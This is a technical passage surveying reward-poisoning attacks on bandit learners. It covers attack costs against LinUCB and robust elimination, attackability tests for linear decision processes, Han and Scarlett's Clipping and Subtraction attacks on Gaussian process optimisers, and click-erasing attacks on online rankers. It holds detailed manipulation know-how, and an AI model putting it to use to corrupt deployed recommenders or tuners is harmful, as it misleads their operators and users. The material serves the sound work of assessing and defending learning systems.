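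The attack cost against Robust Phase Elimination, a learner built to tolerate some corruption, is of order T^(4/5). *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves that when this learner doesn't know the total corruption C, its regret includes an added term of order C². If all of stage one counts as corruption, C is about T₁, so the added term is of order T₁². This term matches T/√T₁ when T₁ = T^(2/5), which makes both of order T^(4/5).

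The attack depends on the learner's robustness, because the learner must recover from stage one. The same paper proves that for any learner whose regret without corruption is at most R, where R is at most T/16, there is a two-armed environment in which corruption of total size 2R makes the regret proportional to T. A learner with near-optimal regret of about √T therefore can't be relied on to recover from corruption of order √T. A first stage of T^(2/5) rounds stays below that level.

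Over 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, these formulas give an attack cost of 1,000 for LinUCB, with a first stage of 100 rounds, and about 1,600 for Robust Phase Elimination, with a first stage of 40 rounds. Over a million rounds, the costs are about 32,000 and 63,000. If the attacker knew the parameter and the learner had regret of √T, the cost over a million rounds would be about 1,000/ε*. The switch between stages leaves a jump in the rewards that a defender can look for.

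### How firm the LinUCB bound is

The cost bound against LinUCB relies on a lemma that LinUCB's regret stays sublinear when the total corruption C is o(√T). For ordinary LinUCB, this can't be true of every kind of corruption. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) splits the error of the learner's estimate into a part due to noise, of order √d for d features, and a part due to corruption, which can be as large as order C. LinUCB's usual confidence interval allows only for the noise, so it may no longer contain the true value. Widening the interval by an amount of order C restores the guarantee, with an extra C√T in the regret, but ordinary LinUCB isn't given C and doesn't widen its interval.

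In the two-arm version of the example, if the attacker reports zeros for the second arm, LinUCB stops choosing it once the arm's confidence interval no longer reaches the target's reward of 1. This takes on the order of log T choices of the second arm. Changes whose total size is of order log T, far below √T, therefore make the learner lose 2 in reward per round from then on.

The leftovers from stage one are less dangerous than this, because the attacker doesn't choose them to mislead the learner in stage two. The T^(3/4) rate may well describe what happens in practice, but an assessor should treat it as proved only for a LinUCB learner with suitably widened intervals.

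### When the test gives the wrong answer

The attacker's test uses an estimate of μ, so it can give the wrong answer when the true gap is close to zero. In the three-arm example with true parameter (1, −0.05), the target's expected reward is −0.05 and the largest gap is 0.05, so the target is attackable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and stage one lasts 100 rounds, the estimate of the target's expected reward has a standard error of 0.05. About one time in six, this estimate is positive and the attacker gives up on a target it could have promoted.

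The opposite mistake is just as likely when the true reward is 0.05. An attacker that estimated it at −0.05 would start an attack that no sublinear budget can sustain. To make the target's reward look like −0.05, it would have to subtract about 0.1 in nearly every round, and it might notice the mistake only because the total amount subtracted kept growing.

Wang and colleagues tested their attacks on LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination in simulations with ten features, 30 arms and 10,000 rounds. They report that the attacks were effective and cost-efficient. However, they resampled each environment until it was attackable, so the experiments only check the theorem in cases where attacks should succeed. They don't show whether LinUCB resists attacks in the other cases, how often the attacker's test is wrong near the boundary, or how common attackable environments are.

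The discarded share could be large. Suppose the feature vectors come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. In ten dimensions, 29 rivals then surround the origin in about 96% of draws, so some weighted average of their feature vectors is zero. In any linear model, the same weighted average of their expected rewards is also zero, so at least one rival has an expected reward of at least 0. No sublinear attack can then promote a target whose expected reward is negative, as it is for about half of randomly chosen targets under these assumptions. This protection doesn't arise on a site that counts clicks, because no reward there is negative.

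### Decision processes and changing contexts

Researchers have since studied the same question for bandits that choose several arms at once and for learners whose actions affect what comes next. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* answers it for linear Markov decision processes, in which the learner plays T episodes of several steps each, and both the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state are linear in known features. The target is now a policy, which specifies an action for every state. The program finds the largest ε such that, in every state the target policy visits, the target action's long-run value exceeds that of any other action by at least ε, while the rewards along the target policy's path stay unchanged. The target is again attackable exactly when this ε is positive, with the same uncertainty about the case where it is zero. When each episode has only one step, the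 result reduces to the one for bandits.

The one-step case also covers bandits whose features change with the user, with states serving as contexts. The attacker must find a single false parameter vector that preserves the target's reward in every context. Suppose the target's features are (0, 1) for one kind of user and (1, 1) for another. The genuine rewards from both kinds of user determine both coefficients, so the attacker can't falsify either. Once the target's features span the whole space, no sublinear attack can make LinUCB choose an arm that isn't already the best for every user. Varied contexts therefore protect a shared-parameter learner far better than a fixed set of arms does. This protection disappears if each arm has its own block of features and parameters, because the target's data then give no information about the other arms' parameters. The earlier sections use this separate-parameter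 model, in which rewards are easy to poison.

The impossibility proof uses LSVI-UCB, the counterpart of LinUCB for decision processes. It replaces the algorithm's constant penalty on large coefficients with one that grows like √t, so that the estimates satisfy the length limit, although the main text calls the algorithm "vanilla" LSVI-UCB. The result that an attacker who doesn't know the parameters can succeed with a total reward change of T^(3/4) also assumes a particular family of optimistic learners, a first stage that succeeds, and a workable schedule of corrections for the target's rewards. If the attacker's procedure returns "non-attackable", only that procedure has failed, and another attack might still work.

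The 2026 experiments also test cases predicted to be robust, which the bandit simulations left out. They use linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, learned from data. The tests cover 100 approximations predicted to be attackable and 100 predicted to be robust, with up to 20,000 episodes for each.

| Task | Predicted attackable: attack reached its goal | Predicted robust: attack failed to reach its goal |
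|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

Predictions that an attack would succeed were almost always right. Predictions that an attacker couldn't succeed without an ever-growing attack cost were wrong in 7% to 12% of cases, or 5% to 8% when judged by whether the cost levelled off. The original tasks aren't linear, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. An assessor who gets a negative ε* from a learned approximation should therefore treat it as evidence of resistance and still test the system itself.

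## Steering a Gaussian process learner towards a region

Linear models need features in which the reward is linear, and many problems have no such features. An engineer tuning a robot's push can choose any position, duration and angle, and the result depends on these settings in an unknown but fairly smooth way. A Gaussian process learner handles such problems by assuming only that similar settings earn similar rewards. Its arms are the points of a continuous space, so the attacker has a target region instead of a target arm.

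This kind of learning is usually called Bayesian optimisation. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) list drug discovery, materials science, robotics and the tuning of machine-learning systems among its uses. Trials in these fields are expensive, so a run may last only a few hundred rounds. Han and Scarlett (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, were the first to study these learners from the attacker's side. Their attacker alters rewards after seeing which point the learner chose, and the attack cost is the sum of the sizes of the changes.

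### How the learner estimates an unknown function

Write f(x) for the expected reward at point x. The model starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how closely the rewards at two points are related. It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. From its past points and rewards, the learner computes an estimate μ(x), called the posterior mean, and a standard deviation s(x), which measures its uncertainty:

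μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and s²(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here y lists the past rewards, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the past points, K holds the kernel values among the past points, and λ is the noise variance the learner assumes. If the kernel is instead the inner product of two feature vectors, the model becomes the shared-parameter linear model of the previous section.

The rewards appear in the formula for μ but not in the one for s, so for a given set of past points, false rewards change the learner's predictions but not its certainty. With a single past reward y, the prediction at x is k·y/(1 + λ), where k is the kernel value between x and the past point. If λ = 0.01 and an attacker lowers that reward by 0.4, the prediction falls by 0.40 at the past point, by 0.38 where the kernel value is 0.95, by 0.20 where it is 0.5, and by almost nothing far away.

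With a local kernel, an attacker can lower the predicted rewards around one peak without affecting those around the next. The linear model doesn't allow this. In the three-arm example of the previous section, every false reward that made one rival arm look worse made the other look better. With a local kernel, the difficulty is instead at the border of the target region, where a falsely low reward for a point just outside also lowers the predictions just inside.

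The kernel determines how smooth f is under the learner's prior. The squared exponential kernel gives very smooth functions. The Matérn family has a smoothness parameter ν, and for large ν it closely resembles the squared exponential. Han and Scarlett mostly use ν = 5/2.

These learners also assume a limit B on how rough f is, measured by the RKHS norm ‖f‖ (for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel generates). A function has a large norm if it is tall or changes a lot over a short distance. For the Matérn kernel, a smooth bump of height h and radius w has a norm of at most order h/w^ν. With ν = 5/2, doubling the height doubles this bound, and halving the radius multiplies it by about 5.7. With a linear kernel, the norm is the length of the parameter vector, so B plays the same role as the length limit in the linear attackability test.

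*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) introduced GP-UCB, which chooses the point with the largest value of

μ(x) + √βₜ · s(x).

In the theory, √βₜ equals B + (σ/√λ)·√(2(γₜ₋₁ + ln(1/δ))), where σ is the noise level and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The maximum information gain, γₜ, is the most that t observations can reveal about f. In d dimensions it grows like (log t)^d for the squared exponential kernel and like t^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel, apart from logarithmic factors. Observations of a rough function in many dimensions keep adding information, so the learner has to keep exploring.

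Han and Scarlett also study an elimination algorithm. It computes the upper and lower confidence bounds μ ± √βₜ·s at every point and permanently discards a point once its upper bound falls below the highest lower bound. It tries the remaining point with the greatest uncertainty.

### A false function that peaks in the right place

To attack, Han and Scarlett choose a false function g. Whenever the learner tries a point x, the attacker adds g(x) − f(x) to the reward, so that the learner sees g plus the usual noise. Their theorem asks three things of g, for some margin Δ:

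1. Every point where g is within Δ of its maximum lies in the target region, and g equals f there.
2. Nowhere does g differ from f by more than B₀.
3. The norm of g is at most B, so g is as smooth as the learner assumes.

The theorem also assumes that, without any attack and for every function that meets the norm limit, the learner makes at most N₀ choices that are more than Δ below the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Under these conditions, and with the same probability, the learner chooses points outside the target region at most N₀ times, and the attack cost is at most B₀·N₀.

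The proof starts from the third condition, which ensures that the learner's guarantee holds for g. The learner therefore makes at most N₀ choices that are clearly suboptimal for g. The first condition ensures that all its other choices fall in the target region and require no change from the attacker. The second limits each change to at most B₀. The attack counts as successful if N₀ grows more slowly than T.

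This adapts the regret argument of the first section to a continuous space. The best of several separate arms is better than the next best by a definite gap, but a continuous space has no such gap because the points beside a peak are almost as good as the peak. The margin Δ replaces the gap, and the attacker has to target a region large enough to contain all the points within Δ of the peak.

Suppose f has one variable, with a peak of 1.0 outside the target region and a peak of 0.7 inside, and the attacker wants a margin of 0.1. Every value outside must then appear to be at most 0.6, so the attacker lowers the outer peak by 0.4 (strictly, by slightly more). If the learner makes at most 50 clearly suboptimal choices, the attacker changes the rewards by at most 0.4 × 50 = 20 in total.

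The third condition restricts how the attacker can remove the outer peak. Let h = f − g be the part that the attacker subtracts. The norm of g is at most ‖f‖ + ‖h‖, so Han and Scarlett assume that ‖f‖ is at most B/2 and design h to meet the same bound. If the outer peak is close to the target region, h has to be narrow, which makes its norm large. The proof therefore relies on the learner's limit on roughness, B, being larger than ‖f‖. Setting B equal to ‖f‖ might leave no room for h in this proof, but it would not make the learner safe, because some attacks that violate the third condition work well in simulation.

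According to Han and Scarlett, a larger B, which allows rougher functions, does not consistently make a function easier or harder to attack. Rough functions can have more local peaks for an attacker to exploit, but a larger B also allows functions that are especially hard to attack.

### How many choices the attacker has to correct

The bounds on N₀ come from Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, who were not studying attacks. They wanted to know how often a learner picks a point that is not good enough, for a user who doesn't care about the last small improvement. For GP-UCB, N₀ is at most the largest N that satisfies

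N ≤ C₁ · γ_N · β_T / Δ², with C₁ = (8/λ) / ln(1 + 1/λ).

For the elimination algorithm, the condition is N ≤ 4C₁ · γ_N · β_N / Δ². The table gives the solutions, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Kernel | GP-UCB | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | (log T · log(1/Δ))^d / Δ² | (log(1/Δ))^(2d) / Δ² |
| Matérn, if d < 2ν | T^(d/(2ν)) / Δ^(2+d/ν) | 1 / Δ^(2(2ν+d)/(2ν−d)) |

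(For elimination with a Matérn kernel, Cai and colleagues print a smaller exponent, 4ν/(2ν − d), but the exponent in the table is what follows from their definition.)

The horizon T does not appear in the right-hand column. GP-UCB occasionally goes back to poor regions because βₜ keeps growing, whereas elimination never returns to a point it has discarded. In a 2021 simulation without an attacker, on a grid of 2,500 points, the elimination algorithm stopped making clearly suboptimal choices after about round 700, while GP-UCB still made a few. An attacker can therefore mislead an elimination learner with a fixed total amount of tampering, however long the run. Once the learner has discarded the true optimum, it won't find it again even if the attacker leaves.

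The attack needs less corruption when the kernel is smoother. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the GP-UCB bound grows like T^0.2 in one dimension, T^0.4 in two and T^0.8 in four. In five dimensions or more it gives no guarantee, but high-dimensional learners can still be vulnerable. In *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) proved that GP-UCB has regret of order T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)), up to logarithmic factors, for every Matérn kernel with ν above 1/2, provided that λ suits the kernel's smoothness. Dividing this regret by Δ gives a bound on N₀, which is of order T^0.85 in six dimensions with ν = 5/2. By Han and Scarlett's theorem, this stronger regret guarantee also extends the range of problems in which an attack provably succeeds with little corruption.

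None of these bounds is useful for a short run. With λ = 1 and a margin of 0.1, C₁/Δ² is about 1,150. A function that reaches 1.0 has a norm of at least 1, so β_T is at least 1, and γ_N is at least ½·ln(1 + N) for any kernel of this type. These values put the bound on N₀ at 4,900 or more, even for the smoothest kernel. The figure of 50 in the example above is therefore an assumption. An assessor who wants a realistic number has to run the learner on the false function and count.

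Better proofs could lower the constants, but small margins will still require a lot of corruption in the worst case. Cai and colleagues prove that for any learner there are functions on which, with probability at least δ, it makes at least on the order of 1/Δ² clearly suboptimal choices, unless the horizon is shorter than that.

### What each attack has to know

All of Han and Scarlett's attacks rely on seeing the chosen point, though an attacker with the past data and the learner's settings could compute it instead, as with LinUCB. This access can matter a great deal. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 algorithm that keeps its regret sublinear even when the total change grows in proportion to T, provided the changes have a fixed maximum size and cannot depend on the chosen point.

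The attacks differ in how much of f the attacker knows beforehand. In the Subtraction attack, the attacker knows the whole function and subtracts a bump wherever a peak outside the target region is too high. One version uses smooth bumps, so that g stays within the norm limit and the theorem applies. The other uses blocks with vertical sides, which are simpler to construct but have no guarantee. In both versions, the attacker has to choose where to put the bumps and how wide to make them. Han and Scarlett found this awkward in three or more dimensions, where the function can't be inspected on a plot, so they left Subtraction out of those experiments.

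Clipping also requires knowledge of f but no design work. Let v be the highest value of f in the target region. The attacker leaves rewards inside the region unchanged and caps everything outside it at v − Δ. The resulting false function usually has sharp corners, and jumps at the region's border, so it violates the smoothness condition and the theorem doesn't cover it. In each round, the attacker uses only v and the true value at the chosen point. When noise is low, the genuine reward approximates the true value well, so an attacker who sees it might need only an estimate of v.

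Aggressive Subtraction requires the attacker to know only the region, not f or the genuine reward. The attacker subtracts the same amount h_max from every reward earned outside the region and nothing from rewards earned inside. The theorem applies if the subtraction increases gradually near the border, the region contains a suitable peak, h_max is large enough and the norm limit is loose enough. The simplified version, which Han and Scarlett used in their experiments, switches abruptly at the border and has no guarantee.

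| Attack | What the attacker must know, besides the chosen point | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, smooth bumps | f, in enough detail to place the bumps | Yes, under its conditions |
| Subtraction, square blocks | The same | No |
| Clipping | f outside the region and its highest value inside | No |
| Aggressive Subtraction, gradual border | The region and a large enough h_max | Yes, under its conditions |
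| Aggressive Subtraction, abrupt border | The same | No |

The attacker needs some knowledge of f to choose a large enough h_max. In the example with peaks of 1.0 and 0.7, h_max has to be 0.4 for a margin of 0.1. An attacker who guessed 0.25 would leave the outer peak at 0.75, still the highest point. The learner would settle there, and the attacker would lower the reward by 0.25 in almost every round without steering the learner to the target region.

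The next table shows how Clipping and Aggressive Subtraction change that example at four points outside the target region, with a margin of 0.1 and h_max = 0.4.

| Point | True value | Value under Clipping | Value under Aggressive Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the outer peak | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Upper slope | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lower slope | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Valley | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

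Neither attack changes a reward by more than 0.4, so B₀ is the same for both. Clipping uses none of its budget on the lower slope or in the valley, while Aggressive Subtraction uses 0.4 wherever the learner goes. But Clipping flattens the top of the peak, and Aggressive Subtraction keeps the peak's shape. The last row also shows a familiar limitation, since no genuine trial can score −0.3 if the reward is a classifier's accuracy.

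### Targets without a peak of their own

The guarantees depend on f having a local peak inside the target region. If f rises steadily from left to right and the target region is a stretch in the middle, the best point in the region is its right-hand edge, and the points just beyond it are even better.

No smooth g can equal f at the edge and fall by Δ immediately after it. If the attacker makes g bend down earlier, so that it peaks inside the region, g can't match f there because f is still rising. The first condition fails in both cases. With the earlier bend, the attacker has to falsify rewards even when the learner does what the attacker wants, so the attack cost can grow in proportion to T.

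Han and Scarlett found that their attacks could still work on such functions, but with more total perturbation. For an assessor, the shape of f around the region matters as much as its value inside. An attacker who would accept any of several regions will look for one that contains a local peak. If f has only one peak, as in many well-behaved tuning problems, every region that excludes it is a difficult target.

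### What the attacks achieved in simulation

In 2022 Han and Scarlett attacked GP-UCB on eleven test problems with one to six dimensions. The learner started with 10 random points and ran for 100 steps on problems with one or two dimensions, and with 50 points for 250 steps on the rest. It used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, fitted beforehand to up to 1,000 samples of the true function, which is more than a real learner would have. Han and Scarlett tried 30 settings of each attack's main parameter under 10 conditions (different starting points, random seeds and versions of the problem), for 300 runs per attack on each problem and nearly 15,000 in total.

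They measured the share of choices that fell in the target region and the normalised cost, which is the total change to the rewards divided by the range of f (its highest value minus its lowest). On most problems, at least one setting gave a successful attack with a normalised cost of around 1 or less. In the running example, if the range of f is 1, a normalised cost of 1 equals only two and a half changes of 0.4.

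Such low attack costs are plausible because the learner in these experiments explores little. It uses βₜ = 0.5·ln(2t), a common practical choice, instead of the larger value from the theory. In round 100, with λ = 0.01, the exploration bonus at a point tried once is only about 0.16. If the attacker reports 0.5 for a peak worth 1.0, that point scores about 0.66, and the learner instead chooses a target whose value it has already estimated accurately at 0.7. Points further up the slope keep larger bonuses, so the learner tries a few more before it moves on. The theorem also doesn't cover experiments with this βₜ, whatever the attack.

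The headline figure comes from the best of 30 settings, chosen after the results were known, whereas a real attacker gets one run. Only an attacker who knows f could test settings on a copy first.

The target regions were also large. For the robot-pushing problems, the region covers about 17% of the possible settings in three dimensions and 9% in four. For Hartmann, a standard six-dimensional benchmark, it covers about 26%. Steering a learner into a region that large is a much weaker result than making it choose one particular setting. On Branin and Camelback, two of the two-dimensional problems, the region already contains one of several equally high global maxima. A learner that ends up there loses nothing, so those runs measure the attacker's control over the learner rather than harm to it.

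Clipping gave the best combination of success and low total perturbation on most problems, including both robot tasks, probably because it changes rewards only where f exceeds the cap, and only by the excess (see the table above). Subtraction usually came second, with smooth bumps slightly ahead of square blocks. It worked less well on Camelback, whose many symmetrical peaks are hard to cover with bumps. Aggressive Subtraction usually needed more perturbation than either but worked well for an attack that requires no knowledge of f.

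The order changed on Bohachevsky, a two-dimensional, bowl-shaped function with a single optimum outside the target region. Here f keeps improving as the learner leaves the region, which is the difficult case described above. Aggressive Subtraction had the highest success rate and the lowest attack cost. Han and Scarlett attribute this to the plateau that Clipping creates. Much of the bowl lies above the cap, so after clipping, a large area looks equally good, and almost as good as the target. The learner has to explore all of it to rule out a hidden peak, and each of those choices adds to the attack cost. Aggressive Subtraction shifts the whole bowl down but preserves its slopes, so after a few trials the learner can tell that most of the area is poor and concentrates on the rest. Making the target region smaller did not change this result.

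### Why a weak attack can cost more than a strong one

On a one-dimensional test function, Clipping with Δ = 0, the gentlest setting, achieved little and required a large total perturbation. With no margin, the plateau outside the region is as high as the best point inside, so the learner keeps sampling the plateau until the end of the run, and the attacker has to perturb the reward each time. The most efficient margin for this function was 17.8. A margin of 42.5 required more perturbation without a clear gain in success, because the lower cap also cut into smaller peaks that would not have drawn the learner away from the target.

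As with separate arms, a smaller margin in theory raises the bound on the attacker's total perturbation. With a smooth kernel, halving the margin in the running example from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies this bound by about 3.5. Han and Scarlett conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the best setting should err towards a stronger attack.

They also tested an attacker that adjusts h_max during the run, lowering it by 10% whenever the learner has chosen the target region three times in a row and raising it by 10% otherwise. On three one-dimensional functions, this made the attack much more effective when h_max started at a poor value. It also removes most of the remaining need to know f, since the attacker can find a sufficient h_max by trial. But the false function changes during the run, as in ACE, so the proof no longer applies and the only evidence is experimental.

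Further tests on a few functions mostly agree with the theory. On Branin and Camelback, learners with the squared exponential kernel were easier to steer than those with a rougher Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2). The elimination algorithm behaved much like GP-UCB. The overall results hardly changed when the learner estimated its kernel parameters during the run, as real systems commonly do. In a few of these runs on one function, however, the attacks did unusually badly. Han and Scarlett suspect that the false rewards led those learners to badly wrong kernel parameters, which made their choices erratic. Against a variant of GP-UCB with wider confidence bounds, the attacker had to change the rewards somewhat more in total.

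### No test yet for when an attack must fail

Han and Scarlett's conditions are sufficient for a successful attack but not necessary. The second is unnecessary if f and g differ greatly only at some remote point that the learner never tries. Clipping succeeds without the third. Han and Scarlett consider the first condition the closest to being necessary, but even without it, the attacker might mislead the learner so badly before the budget runs out that the learner never recovers.

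They add that necessary conditions seemed to be missing even for linear bandits. The quadratic program in the previous section now provides such a test for the linear case, but nobody seems to have published a counterpart for Gaussian processes with general kernels.

A natural test for vulnerability would be to search for a function within the norm limit that matches the true function in the target region and lies below those values by some margin everywhere else. Han and Scarlett's theorem shows that an attacker who finds such a function can succeed. No one has yet proved the converse, that if no such function exists, some no-regret learner withstands every attack of sublinear cost. Until someone does, an assessor can use this test to show that a Gaussian process learner is vulnerable, but not that it is safe.

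### Later attacks on Bayesian optimisation

No newer targeted attack on GP-UCB seems to have appeared by late 2026, and most later work concerns defence. When Bogunovic and colleagues tested attacks on the three-dimensional robot task, GP-UCB did significantly worse under the two most effective ones. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, study continuous arms under a weaker assumption, a limit on how steep f can be. They prove one lower bound on the learner's regret for adversaries who see the chosen point and another for those who don't.

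In 2025, Ezzerg and colleagues introduced an attacker with a different kind of budget, which lets it change only a few rewards, but by any amount. Since the posterior mean is linear in the rewards, a large enough change to one reward can move the mean arbitrarily far from f.

How long a false reward misleads the learner depends on whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the attacker reports 100 once for a point worth 0.1, while the best alternative looks worth 0.7. Ignoring exploration and noise, the average at that point stays above 0.7 until the learner has collected about 165 genuine rewards there. The attacker has changed the reward by 99.9, or about 0.6 per round of delay, which is not efficient if the attack is measured by the total size of its changes. If it is measured by the number of changed rewards, this counts as only one. A false low reward for a good point can last much longer,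 because the learner avoids the point and so doesn't collect the genuine rewards that would correct its estimate.

The first experiment uses a one-dimensional benchmark called the Forrester function, and the attacker knows its true optimum. The attacker reports a fixed low value when the learner chooses a point within 0.2 of the optimum and a fixed high value when the point is more than 0.5 away. It does this at the earliest opportunities until its budget runs out. Acting early matters because the first few observations determine where the learner looks next. The budget grows like T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds, which allows about five changes in 100 rounds. GP-UCB had the highest regret of all the learners tested.

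In the other two experiments, the attacker needs almost no knowledge. In one, GP-UCB tunes the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier over 140 steps, and the attacker crashes the machine in the first few trials, whichever settings the learner has chosen. The system records each crash as a score of −2, while genuine scores lie between 0 and 1. After these crashes, ordinary GP-UCB often avoided the good settings. In the other experiment, the learner tunes the 36 parameters of a controller for a simulated moon landing, and the attacker inserts rewards of −1,000. None of the learners had settled after 300 steps, but Ezzerg and colleagues' robust learners did better than GP-UCB.

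These attacks cause harm without steering the learner to any particular region, and a simple range check would catch a score of −2. But the crash example shows that an attacker may not need access to the reward channel. If the system records failed trials as very low scores, anyone who can make a trial fail can falsify a reward. Leaving failed trials out of the data would prevent this, though it would also hide settings that really cause crashes.

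In *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the attacker moves the chosen point instead of changing the reward. The learner picks a setting, the attacker shifts it by up to a permitted distance, and the system runs the trial at the shifted point. This resembles action poisoning, except that the learner records the shifted point, so its data stay correct. The attacker can spoil individual trials but doesn't harm the learner's estimate of f.

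Outside bandits, *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who changes how much each stored record counts, for instance by deleting or duplicating it, before someone fits a Bayesian model. Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to specify the entire posterior distribution, but here the attacker can target just a particular mean or a different decision. In the experiments, decisions were "surprisingly easy to flip". The method doesn't address learners that keep collecting data, but it is relevant to Bayesian optimisation that starts from stored trials. A defender can use the same calculation to audit how far a decision depends on a few records.

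## Ranking: changing the clicks

The learners described so far choose one arm per round. A search engine or film service usually shows a ranked list instead and learns from users' clicks, which is called online learning to rank. In each round, the learner shows a user an ordered list of K of its L items. With 100 items and ten places, there are more than 10¹⁹ possible lists, so the learner estimates the appeal of each item and builds the list from those estimates.

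The attacker stands between the user and the learner, as in the attack of Jun and colleagues. It sees the list and the clicks, and can change the clicks before the learner records them. The attack cost is the number of clicks it erases or adds.

### How users click

An item's attraction μ is the probability that a user who looks at the item clicks on it. The learner sees the clicks but not where the user looked, so it needs a click model. The two most common ones are these:

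- In the position-based model, the user looks at position k with probability κₖ, whatever the list contains. The item there gets a click with probability κₖμ, and one user can click on several items.
- In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first appealing item and stops. The item in position k gets a click with probability (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)…(1 − μₖ₋₁)·μₖ, where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the attractions from the top down.

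The table applies both models to the same list of three items, with κ set to 1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Position | Attraction | Position-based: looks | Position-based: clicks | Cascade: looks | Cascade: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

In the position-based model, the list gets 0.8 clicks per user, and reversing the order would reduce that to 0.59. In the cascade model, it gets 0.76 in any order, because clicks depend only on the chance that at least one item appeals to the user.

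A missing click is ambiguous in the position-based model, since the user may have rejected the item or never looked at it. Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé (2016), in *Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model*, assume that the learner knows the examination probabilities κ, because page layouts change less often than content. Their algorithm, PBM-UCB, counts expected looks. An item that it has shown N times has collected Ñ of these, the sum of κ over the positions where it appeared. The learner scores the item by

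(clicks / Ñ) + √(N(1 + ε) log t / (2Ñ²)),

where ε is a small constant, and lists the K items with the highest scores in descending order. An item with six clicks from 100 showings in third place has had 30 expected looks, so its estimated attraction is 0.2.

A click is more informative in the cascade model. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) introduced CascadeUCB1, which records the clicked item as a success and every item above it as a rejection. It records nothing for the items below, because the user never saw them. If there is no click, it records every item in the list as a rejection. It then applies the usual UCB rule, with n counting only the rounds in which the user looked at the item.

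### Why attacks on single arms don't carry over

Each click is recorded as 0 or 1, so an attacker can only erase a click that has just arrived or add one that didn't happen. It can't report a reward of −1.65, as in the earlier example of the attack on UCB, or even 0.4. In the cascade model, the altered feedback must also contain at most one click, or the learner could detect that something is wrong.

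Erasing a click can also damage the item that the attacker wants to promote. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, give an example from the cascade model. A user clicks on an upper item and never sees the one below. If the attacker erases the click, the learner concludes that the user read on and rejected the lower item too. (In the printed version the upper item is one that the attacker wants to keep, whose clicks it would leave alone, but the problem is real when the upper item is a rival.)

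Suppose the target is the third item in the table and the attacker erases every click on the first two. As long as the order stays the same, the learner counts every user as having looked at the target, but only 6% click on it, so its estimate of the target's attraction is 0.06 instead of 0.2.

The learner also must fill K places in every round. If the attacker suppresses every item except the target, K − 1 suppressed items still appear each time, and the attacker must keep erasing their clicks for as long as the learner runs.

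### Staying within the limits of a click

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, begin with ordinary UCB, which chooses one arm per round, and rewards of 0 or 1. As in Jun and colleagues' attack, the attacker keeps each rival's reported average below a ceiling:

(target's average) − 2β(N) − Δ₀, or zero if this is negative.

N, the margin Δ₀ and the error bound β(N) are the same as in that attack, with σ = 0.5 for clicks. If the attacker needs to remove only part of a click, it erases the whole click.

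Sometimes even that is not enough. Suppose the learner has chosen a rival 100 times and recorded 20 clicks, the most that a ceiling of 0.2 allows. The target then happens to get few clicks, and the ceiling drops to 0.18. When the learner next picks the rival, the record may contain at most 101 × 0.18 clicks, or about 18. It already contains 20, and the attacker can't erase old clicks.

Zuo and colleagues' attacker therefore keeps the old ceiling for that rival until it can meet the new one. With a ceiling of 0.2, the record can contain at most 20.2 clicks, so the attacker erases the next click if there is one and otherwise does nothing. While the ceiling stays fixed, the limit on recorded clicks never falls, so erasing the latest click is always enough. Zuo and colleagues call this a conservative estimate of the target.

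An outdated ceiling still keeps the rival behind the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average of genuine clicks is within β(N) of the item's true attraction. The old ceiling was set 2β(N) + Δ₀ below the target's average at the time, which was at most β(N) too high, so the ceiling is at least β(N) + Δ₀ below the target's true attraction. The target's later averages are at most β(N) below its true attraction, so the rival stays at least Δ₀ behind.

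By the usual UCB argument, the learner then chooses each rival at most 1 + 3 log T/Δ₀² times. With a target of 0.3, a rival of 0.8, Δ₀ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that allows about 4,100 choices of the rival and 3,300 erased clicks.

The theorem requires the target's attraction to be at least Δ₀, a condition that Zuo and colleagues don't state. Reported averages can't be negative, so a rival can't trail a less attractive target by Δ₀. The proof then doesn't apply, even if the attacker erases every click on the rival. The ceiling also starts at zero for any target, because β(N) is large at first. In the example above, the attacker erases every click on the rival until the learner has chosen the target about 890 times.

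### Filling the rest of the list

Zuo and colleagues' attacker targets a ranker by picking K − 1 auxiliary items at random and protecting them along with the target item. The attacker computes a ceiling from each of these K protected items and keeps every other item below the lowest of these ceilings. Once the learner settles on the protected items, they fill its list, so the attacker has no more clicks to erase. An attacker can protect up to K targets this way.

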